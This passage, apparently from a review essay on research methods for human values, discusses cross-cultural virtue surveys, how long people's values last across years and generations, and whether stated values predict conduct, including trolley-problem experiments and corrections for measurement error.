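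The reply about harm is reasonable, but the one about cows makes the theory hard to refute. If protecting cattle can count as loyalty to kin, it is hard to think of a rule that could not count as some kind of cooperation. The theory also allows people to condemn cooperation when it obstructs greater cooperation, so even admiration for theft need not contradict it. Bloom asked what evidence would contradict the theory. Curry and colleagues answer that their survey looked for societies that rejected these values and found none, which suggests that people who do reject them, such as anarchists who oppose deference, are outliers. They also accept that they have not yet shown that the theory covers all of morality.

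Researchers can instead derive the categories from the societies' own texts. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* does this with lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment.

### Asking people at eight sites

Researchers can also ask people to name virtues in their own words. In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues asked more than 600 people at eight sites to list up to five behaviours that make someone good and up to five that make someone bad. Participants included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers in Vanuatu and Fiji, and city-dwellers in the Tyva Republic in Russia. This method avoids rating scales, which people who cannot read or count may find difficult, and does not require a local word for "moral".

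An answer scored higher the earlier it came in a person's list. The kth of n answers scored (n + 1 − k) ÷ n, so the third of four scored 0.5. The researchers added up each virtue's scores and divided by the total number of people. These virtues scored at least 0.10, leaving out vague answers such as having a "good heart".

| What makes a person good | People who listed it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, shares | 28% | 0.18 |
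| Helpful | 28% | 0.17 |
| Honest | 20% | 0.14 |
| Respectful | 22% | 0.13 |
| Loving | 18% | 0.11 |
| Kind | 14% | 0.10 |

Bravery and respect for property were both below 0.10, although respect for property was the most widespread of the seven values in the ethnographies. The question may partly explain the low figure for property, since people tend to notice respect for property only when someone steals.

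Purzycki and colleagues could not clearly place honesty, love or kindness in any of the theory's seven categories. They classed generosity as reciprocity, whereas Alfano and colleagues classed it as heroism. Curry and colleagues had found ample praise for sharing in the ethnographies but left most of it out because they often could not tell whether the sharing was with kin, friends or people in general. The 60-society study therefore gives little idea of how widely people value generosity, which ranked first when people could answer freely.

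In a free list, the virtue that comes to mind first may not be the one a person would sacrifice the most to defend. Each virtue in the table also came from fewer than a third of the participants. The related study *Gods are watching and so what?* cites an analysis that found no clear agreement between people's free lists and their ratings of how much a god cares about morality. Contact between societies is a problem here too, because Christianity, Hinduism or Buddhism was the main world religion at six of the eight sites.

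Researchers who question living people can also observe what they do. Purzycki and colleagues had participants allocate money in a game designed to detect whether they cheated to favour some people over others. Those who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty in their lists were slightly more likely to follow the rules, but religious beliefs predicted honest play better. The researchers could not establish whether people also played more honestly where more of their neighbours had mentioned honesty. That question matters more for interpreting ethnographies, because an ethnographer usually describes what a community praises rather than what each member believes.

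## Measuring how long values last

To find out whether a value lasts, researchers question the same people again years later, ask successive generations the same questions, or compare texts written at different dates. An ethnographer's book or a free list can't show this, because the book describes a people at the time of the visit and the list records what came to someone's mind on one day.

### Three kinds of stability

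Researchers measure how long values last in three ways, which can give different results. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's relative standing on one value at two different times. It is high if those who cared more about security than their neighbours in 2010 still did in 2020. Profile stability is how consistent one person's ranking of values stays over time. Researchers also track a value's average importance in a whole group. In this invented example, three people rate three values from 0 to 10, then rate them again ten years later.

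| | Honesty 2010 | Honesty 2020 | Security 2010 | Security 2020 | Pleasure 2010 | Pleasure 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Emil | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Farah | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The average for honesty is unchanged, and all three people rank it first both times. But its rank-order stability is −1, the lowest possible, because Dora has gone from valuing it most of the three to valuing it least, and Farah has done the reverse. Security has perfect rank-order stability, but its average has doubled, and all three people now rank it above pleasure.

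Researchers need averages to show that a society has kept a value, and individual profiles to show that people have kept their priorities. Rank-order stability shows only that differences between people last. It is a poor guide to fundamental values because people differ little on a value that everyone holds strongly. If everyone in a town rates honesty 8 or 9, small changes in those ratings will reorder the townspeople even though nobody has stopped caring about honesty.

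### Following the same people

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019) reviews studies of 25 samples of adults who answered questions about the Schwartz values at least twice. Rank-order stability was moderate to high, even when people went through potentially life-changing transitions. Average scores changed little, and rarely in the way theory or one-off surveys had suggested.

Several other studies have measured how values change over time. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) followed 465 students from age 15 to 18. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) used seven surveys of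 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 at the start. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two German panels. One followed peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, and the other covered the general population over 26 years.

| Sample | People | Time between the surveys compared | Rank-order correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 465 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 |
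| Young adults | 270 | 4 years | 0.69 on average, then 0.77 |
| Dutch adults | 1,599 | 12 years | 0.38 to 0.48 |
| German peace activists | 242 | 3½ years | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| German general population | 7,833 | 2 to 9 years | 0.32 to 0.72 |

The Dutch figures look low, but most of the shortfall was there after a single year. Between 2008 and 2009 the correlation averaged 0.53, and between 2008 and 2020 it averaged 0.44. Since people's answers waver even within weeks, much of the early drop is probably noise. If nobody's values really changed in the first year, the one-year figure measures noise alone, and dividing by it gives an estimate of the true stability over 12 years:

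0.44 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 0.83.

If some people did change in that first year, the true figure is lower.

The same correction removes most of the differences between values. The 12-year correlation was highest for self-direction (0.48) and lowest for power (0.38), but the corrected figures are 0.85 and 0.84. The corrected correlations for all nine values that Leijen and colleagues measured are between 0.78 and 0.87, with benevolence near the bottom and hedonism at the top. On this measure, the values that people rate highest do not last longer than the others.

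Profile stability over the 12 years averaged 0.61. It was 0.64 for the baby boomers and 0.48 for the youngest generation, and a quarter of all participants scored below 0.47. These figures somewhat overstate the stability of individuals' values, because most people have similar priorities. The adolescent study allowed for this by also measuring the stability of what was distinctive in each student's profile, which averaged 0.45, compared with 0.66 for the whole profile.

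In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) studied 10,860 members of the same Dutch panel. Between 41% and 55% of the variation in value ratings came from the same person giving different ratings at different times. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe this as people's values changing, but it also includes variation from careless or wavering answers. Differences between people in their steady upward or downward trends explained only 1–2% of the variation.

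Averages changed slowly, and some of the change depends on what the questions covered. In the German general population, conservation became more important between the ages of about 21 and 45, and self-enhancement became less important. But the panel measured conservation by how much people cared about a happy relationship and having children, and self-enhancement by how much they cared about career success and being able to afford things. Many of these people presumably started families in those years. Conservation also rose among the peace activists, whose questionnaire asked about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, so family life is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

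### Age, generation and period

When older and younger people give different answers in a single survey, the cause may be their age or their generation, and the survey alone cannot separate the two. Following the same people over time rules out generation as the cause of a change within a person, but the change may still come from ageing or from events between surveys, whose influence researchers call a period effect.

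More data of the same kind will not solve the problem. Suppose that

rating = a × age + g × year of birth + p × year of survey.

A person's age plus their year of birth equals the year of the survey, to within a year. Adding any number to the yearly effects of age and year of birth, and subtracting it from the yearly effect of survey year, therefore leaves every predicted rating the same. For example, if concern for security rose by 0.02 points with each year of age, the data would look the same as if age had no effect, each later year of birth lowered concern by 0.02 points, and events raised everyone's concern by 0.02 points a year. Researchers need an assumption or outside information to choose between such explanations.

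Two teams separated age from generation differently in the Dutch panel. Leijen and colleagues measured each person's age relative to the average for their generation, so they attributed the large differences between generations to generation rather than age. Smallenbroek and Stanciu let age explain differences across the whole adult range, divided people into ten birth cohorts, and used unemployment and economic growth to represent events. They concluded that age explained most of the differences that Leijen and colleagues had attributed to generation.

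The teams agreed that generations differ in hedonism. On a centred scale, people born between 1980 and 1992 rated it 0.60 in 2008, and those born between 1925 and 1945 rated it 0.08. Leijen and colleagues found no significant change in any generation over the next 12 years, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu found a very slight rise. If the difference is generational, the Dutch population as a whole will value pleasure more as the oldest generation dies out, even if no individual's values change.

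A single survey can be misleading about how people's values change. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 adults in New Zealand for three years. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu's summary, older people rated conservation values higher than younger people did, yet individuals lowered their ratings of those values during the study. Anyone who had seen only the first survey would probably have predicted a rise.

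### What major events change

If values are durable, they should change little even after major events. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies of events such as education, emigration, war and economic crisis. The overall effect was small, with a Hedges' g of 0.33, meaning that the averages compared differed by roughly a third of a standard deviation.

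War and terrorism had the largest effect, 0.94 on conservation values, but this figure comes from only three samples. Regional economic events had the next largest, 0.79, also on conservation values and from only two samples. Emigration had effects of 0.20 to 0.22, and education 0.23 to 0.32. But the passing of time, with no particular event, had effects of 0.28 to 0.46, so much of the change that seems to result from education or emigration may have happened anyway.

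Every average in the analysis is positive, even for opposite groups of values. If a positive average meant an increase, education would increase both openness to change and conservation. Pop and David did not predict a direction, so the averages may show only the size of a change, whether it was an increase or a decrease. Random fluctuations would then also produce a positive average, and the figures would overstate how much events change people's values. The studies also differed so much that Pop and David decline to treat 0.33 as one global effect.

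Some changes in values soon reverse, so a study that stops shortly after an event can mistake a brief reaction for a lasting change. For *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch (2024) surveyed 1,328 German students in four rounds between January 2019 and January 2022. The students stated their priorities while working through a real decision of their own. During the second lockdown they gave less priority to family and partner and more to intellectual fulfilment and nature. These priorities later moved back towards their old levels, and only a rise in the priority given to freedom and independence lasted longer. Some of the movement may come from who took part, because each round surveyed different students. Hannes and colleagues also cite research on Finnish students, whose values changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but returned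 to their earlier levels within five months.

### Whether strongly held values last longer

The values people consider more important might also last longer, because people often act on the values they care about a lot and may strengthen them by doing so. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* with 2,875 Australians, who completed a best-worst task with 20 values in 2017 and 2019.

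An ordinary correlation gives one figure for everybody. Lake and colleagues wanted separate figures for different levels of importance, so they used quantile regression. This method can fit a line with 80% of the 2019 scores below it, or 20%, rather than a line through the average 2019 score at each 2017 score. They fitted each line in both directions, predicting 2019 scores from 2017 scores and the reverse, and combined the two slopes into a "quantile correlation". They treat the quantile correlation at the 80th percentile as the value's stability among people who hold it strongly.

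| Value | Ordinary correlation | 20th percentile | 50th percentile | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (resources) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Tradition | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Universalism (animals) | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Humility | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Security (societal) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

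For most values the figure rises steeply. At the 80th percentile it averages 0.77, about the same as for personality traits such as sociability, which show no such rise. Lake and colleagues conclude that highly prioritised values are a more central part of the self.

The method could produce this result even if everyone were equally unstable. Suppose chance doubles half of all scores and halves the rest. People who scored 0.5 in 2017 then score 0.25 or 1 in 2019, and people who scored 2 score 1 or 4. The upper line rises from 1 to 4 and the lower line from 0.25 to 1, so the upper line is four times as steep, even though both groups changed by the same proportion.

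Lake and colleagues' scoring makes this pattern quite likely. Their scores run from 0.25 to 4, and a value that a person picks equally often as most and least important scores 1, so the range above 1 is four times as wide as the range below it. The scoring is probably not the whole explanation, because extra analyses that included a rating scale gave results in the same direction as the main one. A more direct test would group people by a value's rank among their own values in 2017 and count how many places it had moved by 2019.

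Even if the pattern is real, it does not mean that the top-ranked values last longest. The percentiles compare people with one another, so someone at the 80th percentile for power may still value power much less than kindness. Benevolence and security, which the sample as a whole ranked highest, were also the clearest exceptions to the pattern. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms lead everyone to act on these values, however much they personally care about them. If so, a person could keep being helpful for decades mainly because other people expect it.

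### Four decades in 76 countries

Repeated surveys can show whether societies keep their values, although no panel has followed people for a lifetime. Scimex's news summary *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* describes how Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated every country's average answer and measured how widely those averages were spread in each of the survey's seven rounds.

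The spread between countries grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94% for prostitution and by 61% for euthanasia. The other four of the seven questions with the greatest divergence were about divorce, abortion, suicide and obedience in children. Countries diverged fastest on questions that set individual freedom against obedience to the group. The rate did not differ significantly with how closely a question was tied to religious or secular attitudes, although the importance of teaching children religious faith was among the values that diverged.

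On the other 13 questions, countries did not move apart. Two places can grow closer even where the world as a whole diverges. Between 2000 and about 2021, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

Values can change everywhere without diverging, because the spread between countries stays constant if they all change by the same amount. Values can also diverge because some countries change while others keep theirs. That is largely what happened here, since acceptance of the diverging practices rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who wanted children to be obedient fell from 39% to 18%, while among Pakistanis it rose from 32% to 49%.

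The set of countries surveyed changed over time, which could have made values appear to diverge when they had not. Jackson and Medvedev still found divergence when they kept only the 18 countries that took part in at least five rounds. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s, so the divergence may have slowed.

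Many of the questions whose answers diverged most are about particular practices rather than broad values. A woman who once condemned divorce may come to accept it because she now thinks children suffer more in an unhappy marriage, even though her concern for children has not changed. The survey is therefore better evidence of change in moral precepts than in the values behind them. Because each round questions new people, the survey also cannot show how much of the change comes from individuals changing their minds and how much from younger generations replacing older ones.

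### Moral language in dated texts

Texts go back much further than surveys. Researchers can count value words, or track topics made up of related words, in books or newspapers from each decade. Hannes and colleagues describe how van de Poel and colleagues tracked such topics in news from six countries between 2016 and 2020. In the first months of the pandemic, safety and health came up more often, and democracy, privacy and economic equality less often. The pattern then partly reversed, much as the German students' priorities did.

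Journalists may have written more about health because it was under threat, not because people valued it more. Frequency measures attention, which can change in a week. These short-term changes matter less over longer periods, but two other problems grow.

Word counts can mislead because words change their meaning. In Shakespeare's time, people who called a woman "honest" often meant that she was chaste. A program that counts "honest" over four centuries will add up praise for two different virtues. Researchers can check for this by looking at which words appear near "honest" in each period, but a value may also survive under a new name. A fall in the use of "charity" could mean that writers cared less about the poor or that they had begun to write "welfare" instead.

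The other problem is that archives change their mix of texts. Suppose that sermons use "duty" 10 times in every 10,000 words and technical manuals use it once. If sermons shrink from half of an archive to a tenth, with manuals making up the rest, the overall rate falls from

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

to

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

Duty seems to have lost two thirds of its importance because the mix of sermons and engineering texts changed, even though neither preachers nor engineers changed how they wrote. Comparing sermons only with other sermons avoids this error, provided that the same sorts of people kept writing them. Even then, the older texts come only from people who could write and whose work somebody chose to keep.

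### Deep, or continually taught

Ratings of a value may stay stable for fifty years because people hold it for its own sake, or because parents, schools and employers have rewarded it throughout that time. Researchers can't tell which from the stable ratings alone.

The second possibility fits a model by Bardi and Goodwin, which Hannes and colleagues describe, in which a single reminder or bout of reflection shifts a person's priorities only briefly. Lasting change usually requires repetition, though one very powerful event can be enough. If repetition can establish a value, it may also keep it in place. Most members of the Dutch and German panels presumably lived in the same country throughout, with many of the same people around them, so the stability of their values may partly reflect the stability of their surroundings.

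A better test is whether values last when people's surroundings change. Migrants' values change little on average, which is some evidence that values do not depend entirely on what is rewarded locally, although many migrants keep in touch with people who share their old values. The end of communism in Europe suggests that values depend more on their surroundings. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) used surveys from 1990 to 2014 and found that Europeans' values diverged along a new geopolitical divide that formed after the Soviet collapse. Institutions may have shaped the values on each side, but countries may also have chosen alliances that suited their citizens' existing values.

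People also choose their surroundings. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues cite a study of English police trainees which suggested that training strengthens values mainly in people who already held them. Someone who values order may join the police, and police work may then make them value it more. In that case, reward helps to maintain the value, but the person sought out the reward because they already held the value.

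The most informative cases are people who lost the support for a value without choosing to, such as refugees or believers whose government closed their churches. If they keep the value for decades and teach it to their children even when this makes their lives harder, depth explains their behaviour much better than reward does. If they give it up, the value may still have been deep, because people can value something for its own sake and later be persuaded they were wrong.

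## How far stated values match conduct

Refugees who live by a value through decades of hardship show that they hold it. Few people face such a test, so researchers usually compare people's questionnaire ratings with their ordinary behaviour. In most of these studies, however, participants reported their own behaviour, which can make the match look closer than it is.

### Values and reported acts

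Bardi and Schwartz (2003) set the pattern for this research by choosing acts they expected to express each of the ten Schwartz values, then comparing people's values with how often they performed those acts. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) summarise the results in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*. Acts correlated most strongly with the value they were chosen to express, and less strongly with neighbouring values on the circle. The correlations were stronger for stimulation, tradition and hedonism than for security, achievement, conformity and benevolence, the value people in most nations rank first.

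Some studies of this kind also ask partners or peers how the participants behave. In *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, Myyry, Helkama and colleagues (2021) cite the 2003 research among the evidence that values agree more closely with people's own reports of their conduct than with other people's reports or with real behaviour. They explain that values are part of how people see themselves, and people want to appear consistent. Self-reports therefore probably exaggerate the link between values and conduct. Partners' reports may well understate it, because a husband, for example, sees only some of what his wife does and may describe her general character instead of recalling particular acts.

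A later study used Schwartz's nineteen narrower values. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* (Yang, 2025) reports that 18 of the 19 correlated more strongly with the acts chosen to express them than with any other acts. But researchers had chosen those acts because they resembled the values. One act for conformity to rules is paying the full fare even when you could avoid it. Someone who has just said that following rules matters to them is unlikely to admit to dodging fares.

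Skimina and colleagues reduced this problem by using a list of everyday acts that was not designed to measure values. They asked 703 people in Poland how often in the past year they had done each of 209 things, from washing dishes to visiting a casino. Two weeks later, the same people answered the portrait questionnaire for the nineteen values. The researchers centred the value scores and controlled for age and gender. Most correlations between values and acts were weak. The table gives the strongest correlation for six of the values.

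| Value | Act | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Listened to a religious programme | 0.37 |
| Self-direction (thought) | Bought a book | 0.32 |
| Hedonism | Became intoxicated | 0.26 |
| Universalism (nature) | Changed a habit to reduce environmental impact | 0.25 |
| Power (dominance) | Made a bed | −0.17 |
| Benevolence (caring) | Read a book about fashion | −0.15 |

Nine values, including both narrower forms of benevolence, were not associated with a clear pattern of acts. This is weak evidence about benevolence, because the list of acts included almost nothing about how people treat their friends and relatives. It did include giving money to charity, which correlated at only 0.05 with concern for the equality and protection of all people.

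For each value, Skimina and colleagues also combined the ten acts that correlated most strongly with it. The combined scores correlated with the values at 0.25 to 0.45, with an average of 0.32. Several acts together are usually better evidence than one, but the researchers picked the acts after seeing the results and tested them on the same people. With 209 acts and 703 people, the ten strongest correlations would average about 0.09 by chance, even for a value with no connection to any act. If those ten acts were unrelated to one another, their combined score would correlate with the value at √10 × 0.09, or about 0.28. Real acts are related, which lowers this figure, but some of the 0.32 must still come from the selection. Choosing the acts in one half of the sample and testing them in the other would show how much.

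In their second study, Skimina and colleagues asked about acts soon after they happened. Phones prompted 374 people in Poland, mostly women in their twenties, seven times a day for a week. At each prompt, participants wrote what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, said whether they had chosen to do it, and rated how important nine values had been to them at the time. The researchers excluded some unusable answers and the activities that people had not chosen, which left 9,416 acts.

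People gave some values unusually high ratings for particular acts. For watching television, 49% of these high ratings went to enjoying oneself and 6% to helping people one cares about. Helping people one cares about received the largest share for cleaning and washing clothes (36%) and for cooking (27%). Housework recorded in a time diary may therefore reflect benevolence.

Some of the questions did not work as intended. To measure the value of power over resources, the researchers asked how important it was to "gain some advantage for yourself", and participants rated this highly for sleeping, eating and resting. The study also compares two reports that the same person made at the same moment, so it shows what people thought they were acting for, but not whether those who rate benevolence highly on a questionnaire cook for others more often. The researchers also left out unchosen activities,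 which were 31% of the total and are the situations in which people are most likely to act against their values.

To study moral conduct, Myyry and colleagues gave 758 students in Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Portugal a list of good and bad acts and asked which they had done. Students who put the welfare of others above their own success and status reported more helpful acts. Transgressions were related both to this contrast and to how students ranked pleasure against conformity. The researchers did not check any of the reports, but some of the transgressions were secret, and self-report has an advantage there because a partner would not know about them.

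### Sharing money

When researchers ask people to divide something, they can observe a choice instead of relying on memory. In *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, Nezlek (2024) used a standard test in which people divide points with a stranger. A typical item offers three options: 480 points each, 540 for yourself and 280 for the stranger, or 480 for yourself and 80 for the stranger. The third option gives you no more than the first, so it appeals only to someone who wants to get more than the stranger. Among 1,655 university students, those who favoured cooperative divisions rated benevolence, universalism and conformity higher, while those who favoured the other two kinds rated hedonism, achievement and power higher.

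The pattern fits Schwartz's theory, but in a sample this large even a small difference can be statistically significant. The points in this test are also usually hypothetical, so participants give up nothing by being generous.

People can be less generous than they expected when the money is real. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, by Colman, Gold and Pulford, cites a 2012 experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues on paying to spare someone else mild electric shocks. People said they would give up more money than they did when the shocks were real. In Purzycki and colleagues' allocation game, naming honesty as a virtue also only weakly predicted conduct.

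### Hypothetical and real dilemmas

Much of what psychologists know about moral choice comes from stories such as the runaway trolley. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people act as their answers to such stories suggest. At Ghent University in Belgium, 192 students came one at a time to a laboratory where two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one, were connected to an electroshock machine. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

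Of the students who faced real mice, 84% pressed the button. Only 66% of those who read about the situation said they would.

All the students had also judged ten written dilemmas, rating how appropriate it was to harm one victim to save several. Among those who only read about the mice, students who approved of such sacrifices were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no link. Among those who faced the real cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Measures of empathy, psychopathy and how important students thought it was to be moral did not predict the real decision either. But students who approved of sacrifice on paper had fewer doubts and less discomfort about the real decision, and those among them who pressed the button did so sooner.

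Bostyn et al. conclude that research on hypothetical dilemmas has little predictive value for actual behaviour. This is too strong, as Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out. Students' answers to the other dilemmas were significantly linked to their choices in the hypothetical mouse dilemma and not to their choices with the real cages, but the difference between the two links was not significant. From the published figures, the odds ratio for the real cages could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 for the hypothetical dilemma. Bostyn et al. accepted the point but replied that their study was too small to compare the two links properly, since it had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Students in the hypothetical group also judged the mouse dilemma just after the other dilemmas, while the rest came to the laboratory one or two weeks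 later. That delay alone could have weakened the link.

In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) combined the students' ratings of causing the harm and of refusing to cause it into a single score, which came close to predicting the real decisions. The original researchers objected that this score discards information, since people who approve of both options get the same score as people who approve of neither. Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley dilemmas are best for finding out why people judge one case differently from another, such as pulling a lever and pushing a man off a footbridge. Such comparisons can help explain these judgments even if the answers don't predict who will press a button.

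The students may also have doubted the set-up. On average they were 55% sure that no shock would come. Leaving out the 12 who were certain of this did not change the results, and most of the students felt very uncomfortable. But someone who thinks there is an even chance that the shock is fake is making a different decision from someone who is sure it is real. Colman and colleagues object to deceiving participants partly for this reason.

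Their own earlier experiment had real consequences. Children in a Ugandan orphanage were due to receive extra meals, and participants could click a switch so that one child, rather than five, lost a meal. The gap between what people said and what they did was the reverse of the gap in the mouse experiment.

| Who would lose out | Participants | Said they would intervene | Did intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
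| Mice | Belgian | 66% | 84% |
| Children | British | 91% | 80% |
| Children | Chinese | 73% | 49% |

Researchers therefore have no simple way to correct for the gap between what people say and do, such as assuming that people are always more willing to sacrifice one for many than they admit. The experiments differed in the victims, the kind of harm and the distance from the victims, so nobody can say which difference reversed the gap.

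*What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* describes a later experiment in which Bostyn replaced the mice with people. Two weeks after answering hypothetical dilemmas, participants entered a room where three volunteers sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the volunteers would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder. The participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again.

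*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that hypothetical answers moderately predicted real choices among 794 participants in two studies, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". This is better evidence than the mouse experiment because it comes from about four times as many participants and people really got hurt. The result suggests that the earlier study missed a real but limited link.

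About a third of participants switched the second time, and Bostyn says that a person's first choice told the researchers nothing about the second. This may seem odd if two thirds of people chose the same thing twice, but both can be true. Suppose that 79% of people redirect the shock on each occasion, with no connection between one person's two choices. The share who switch would be

2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33.

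Most participants who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly. Someone who cares about fairness may redirect the shock the first time and leave it alone the second, because the third volunteer has already suffered. An observer who judged each choice only by whether it minimised harm would call this person inconsistent. Others thought that pain was easier to bear in company, or did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. None of these reasons fits neatly into the standard contrast between minimising harm and refusing to cause it.

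Everyday situations raise a wider range of values than trolley problems do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared people's questionnaire answers with their choices in scenarios based on Reddit posts. In one scenario, a mother learns that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house, although they had agreed to discuss such introductions first. Participants chose among four responses that a language model had written, each to express a different value. One response was to remind him of the family traditions they had agreed to uphold. The researchers recruited 55 Americans and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. These participants answered a 40-item portrait questionnaire and then about 110 scenarios.

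Across the ten Schwartz values, the group's average ratings correlated at 0.41 with how often the group chose each value in the scenarios. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting, but the scenarios were hypothetical, so the study compares two ways of asking people about their values and does not measure conduct. The correlation also rests on only ten pairs of averages, so the true figure could be zero or 0.8, and it does not show whether individuals chose in line with their own ratings. Some of the mismatch may come from the options, since a mother who cares deeply about tradition could still think that mentioning it would be useless in the situation described. When scenarios came up twice, participants gave the same answer 69% of the time.

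### How correlations can mislead

Weak correlations between values and conduct do not necessarily mean that values have little influence. As with text scores, random error in either measure makes a correlation smaller. On average, the correlation that researchers observe is

true correlation × √(reliability of the value score × reliability of the behaviour measure).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.50, the value score has a reliability of 0.7 and the measure of behaviour has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation will be about

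0.50 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23.

A reliability of 0.3 is plausible for a single act, because so much depends on the occasion. Whether a generous woman gives to a street collector today may depend on whether she has any coins. Combining several acts helps a great deal. By a standard formula, ten acts that each have a reliability of 0.3 have a combined reliability of

(10 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.81,

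which would raise the observed correlation to about 0.38. The mouse experiment recorded only one decision per student, so it could easily have shown a weak link even if the students' principles had a strong influence on their conduct in general.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. When the same person reports both their values and their behaviour, a wish to look good can affect both answers and raise the correlation. The studies of reported acts probably contain both related and unrelated errors, so their correlations could be too high or too low overall.

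Even with perfect measures, a correlation across people can fail to show that a value guides conduct, because it tests only whether those who hold the value more strongly act on it more. If everyone in a village valued honesty equally and returned every lost wallet because of it, the data would show no correlation between valuing honesty and returning wallets, because neither would vary from person to person.

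Real groups are rarely so uniform, but small differences have a similar effect. Suppose each extra point on a value scale leads a person to perform one more honest act a month, while other influences vary with a standard deviation of one act. If the value has a standard deviation of s across people, its correlation with honest acts is

s ÷ √(s² + 1).

The correlation is 0.71 when s is 1 and 0.20 when s is 0.2, although each point of honesty has the same effect on conduct in both cases.

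This problem is most serious for the values most likely to be fundamental, because nearly everyone holds them. It may explain why benevolence had weaker links with behaviour than stimulation did. Another possible reason, as Lake and colleagues suggested, is that social norms make people behave kindly whatever their values. Myyry and colleagues describe a study in which values were more closely linked to empathy in men than in women, who are expected to show empathy. But they also cite work by Schwartz and colleagues that found no sign that pressure to follow norms weakens the link between values and behaviour, so this explanation remains open.

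Researchers cannot separate these two explanations by comparing different people. They would have to see whether the same people stay kind when nobody is watching or expects kindness of them.

The correlation between a value and a behaviour can also disappear when people do the same thing for opposite reasons. The psychologist Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues call such acts value-ambivalent. In the Polish phone study, people linked working both to being better than others and to doing what someone else expected. If some employees stay late out of ambition and others out of obedience, their hours may correlate with neither value, even though each employee is acting on one of them.

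### Reading a mismatch

Suppose a man rates helping people in need near the top of his values, but the local food bank has no record of a gift from him. At least five explanations are possible, and each predicts something the others do not.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Insincerity: he only claims to hold the value | He rates it much lower when he is sure that his answers are anonymous, and he gives only when others will know |
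| Constraint: he lacks the money, time or opportunity | He starts giving soon after the obstacle goes, without any persuasion |
| Weak will: he could give and wants to, but keeps failing to | He regrets it, and privately accepts an arrangement that commits him to future gifts |
| A poor measure: the rating or the record is wrong | Repeated questions give a lower rating, or a fuller record shows gifts the first one missed |
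| A single act set against a general value | He often helps people in need in other ways and on other occasions |

Insincerity and weak will are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the man has money to spare and keeps it. A private offer to deduct a donation from next year's pay can help distinguish them. Someone who wants to give but keeps putting it off should welcome the offer, while someone who only wants to seem generous has no reason to accept. The test is less useful if the man has deceived himself, because he may believe he is generous and give the same rating anonymously, yet find an excuse to refuse.

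Other people's expectations can keep people from acting on their values, as can the financial, institutional and time pressures that Yang lists. According to Myyry and colleagues, several studies have found that people who care a lot about conformity are less likely to act on their other values. Because conformity is itself one of these people's values, removing this obstacle would not simply reveal what they wanted all along.

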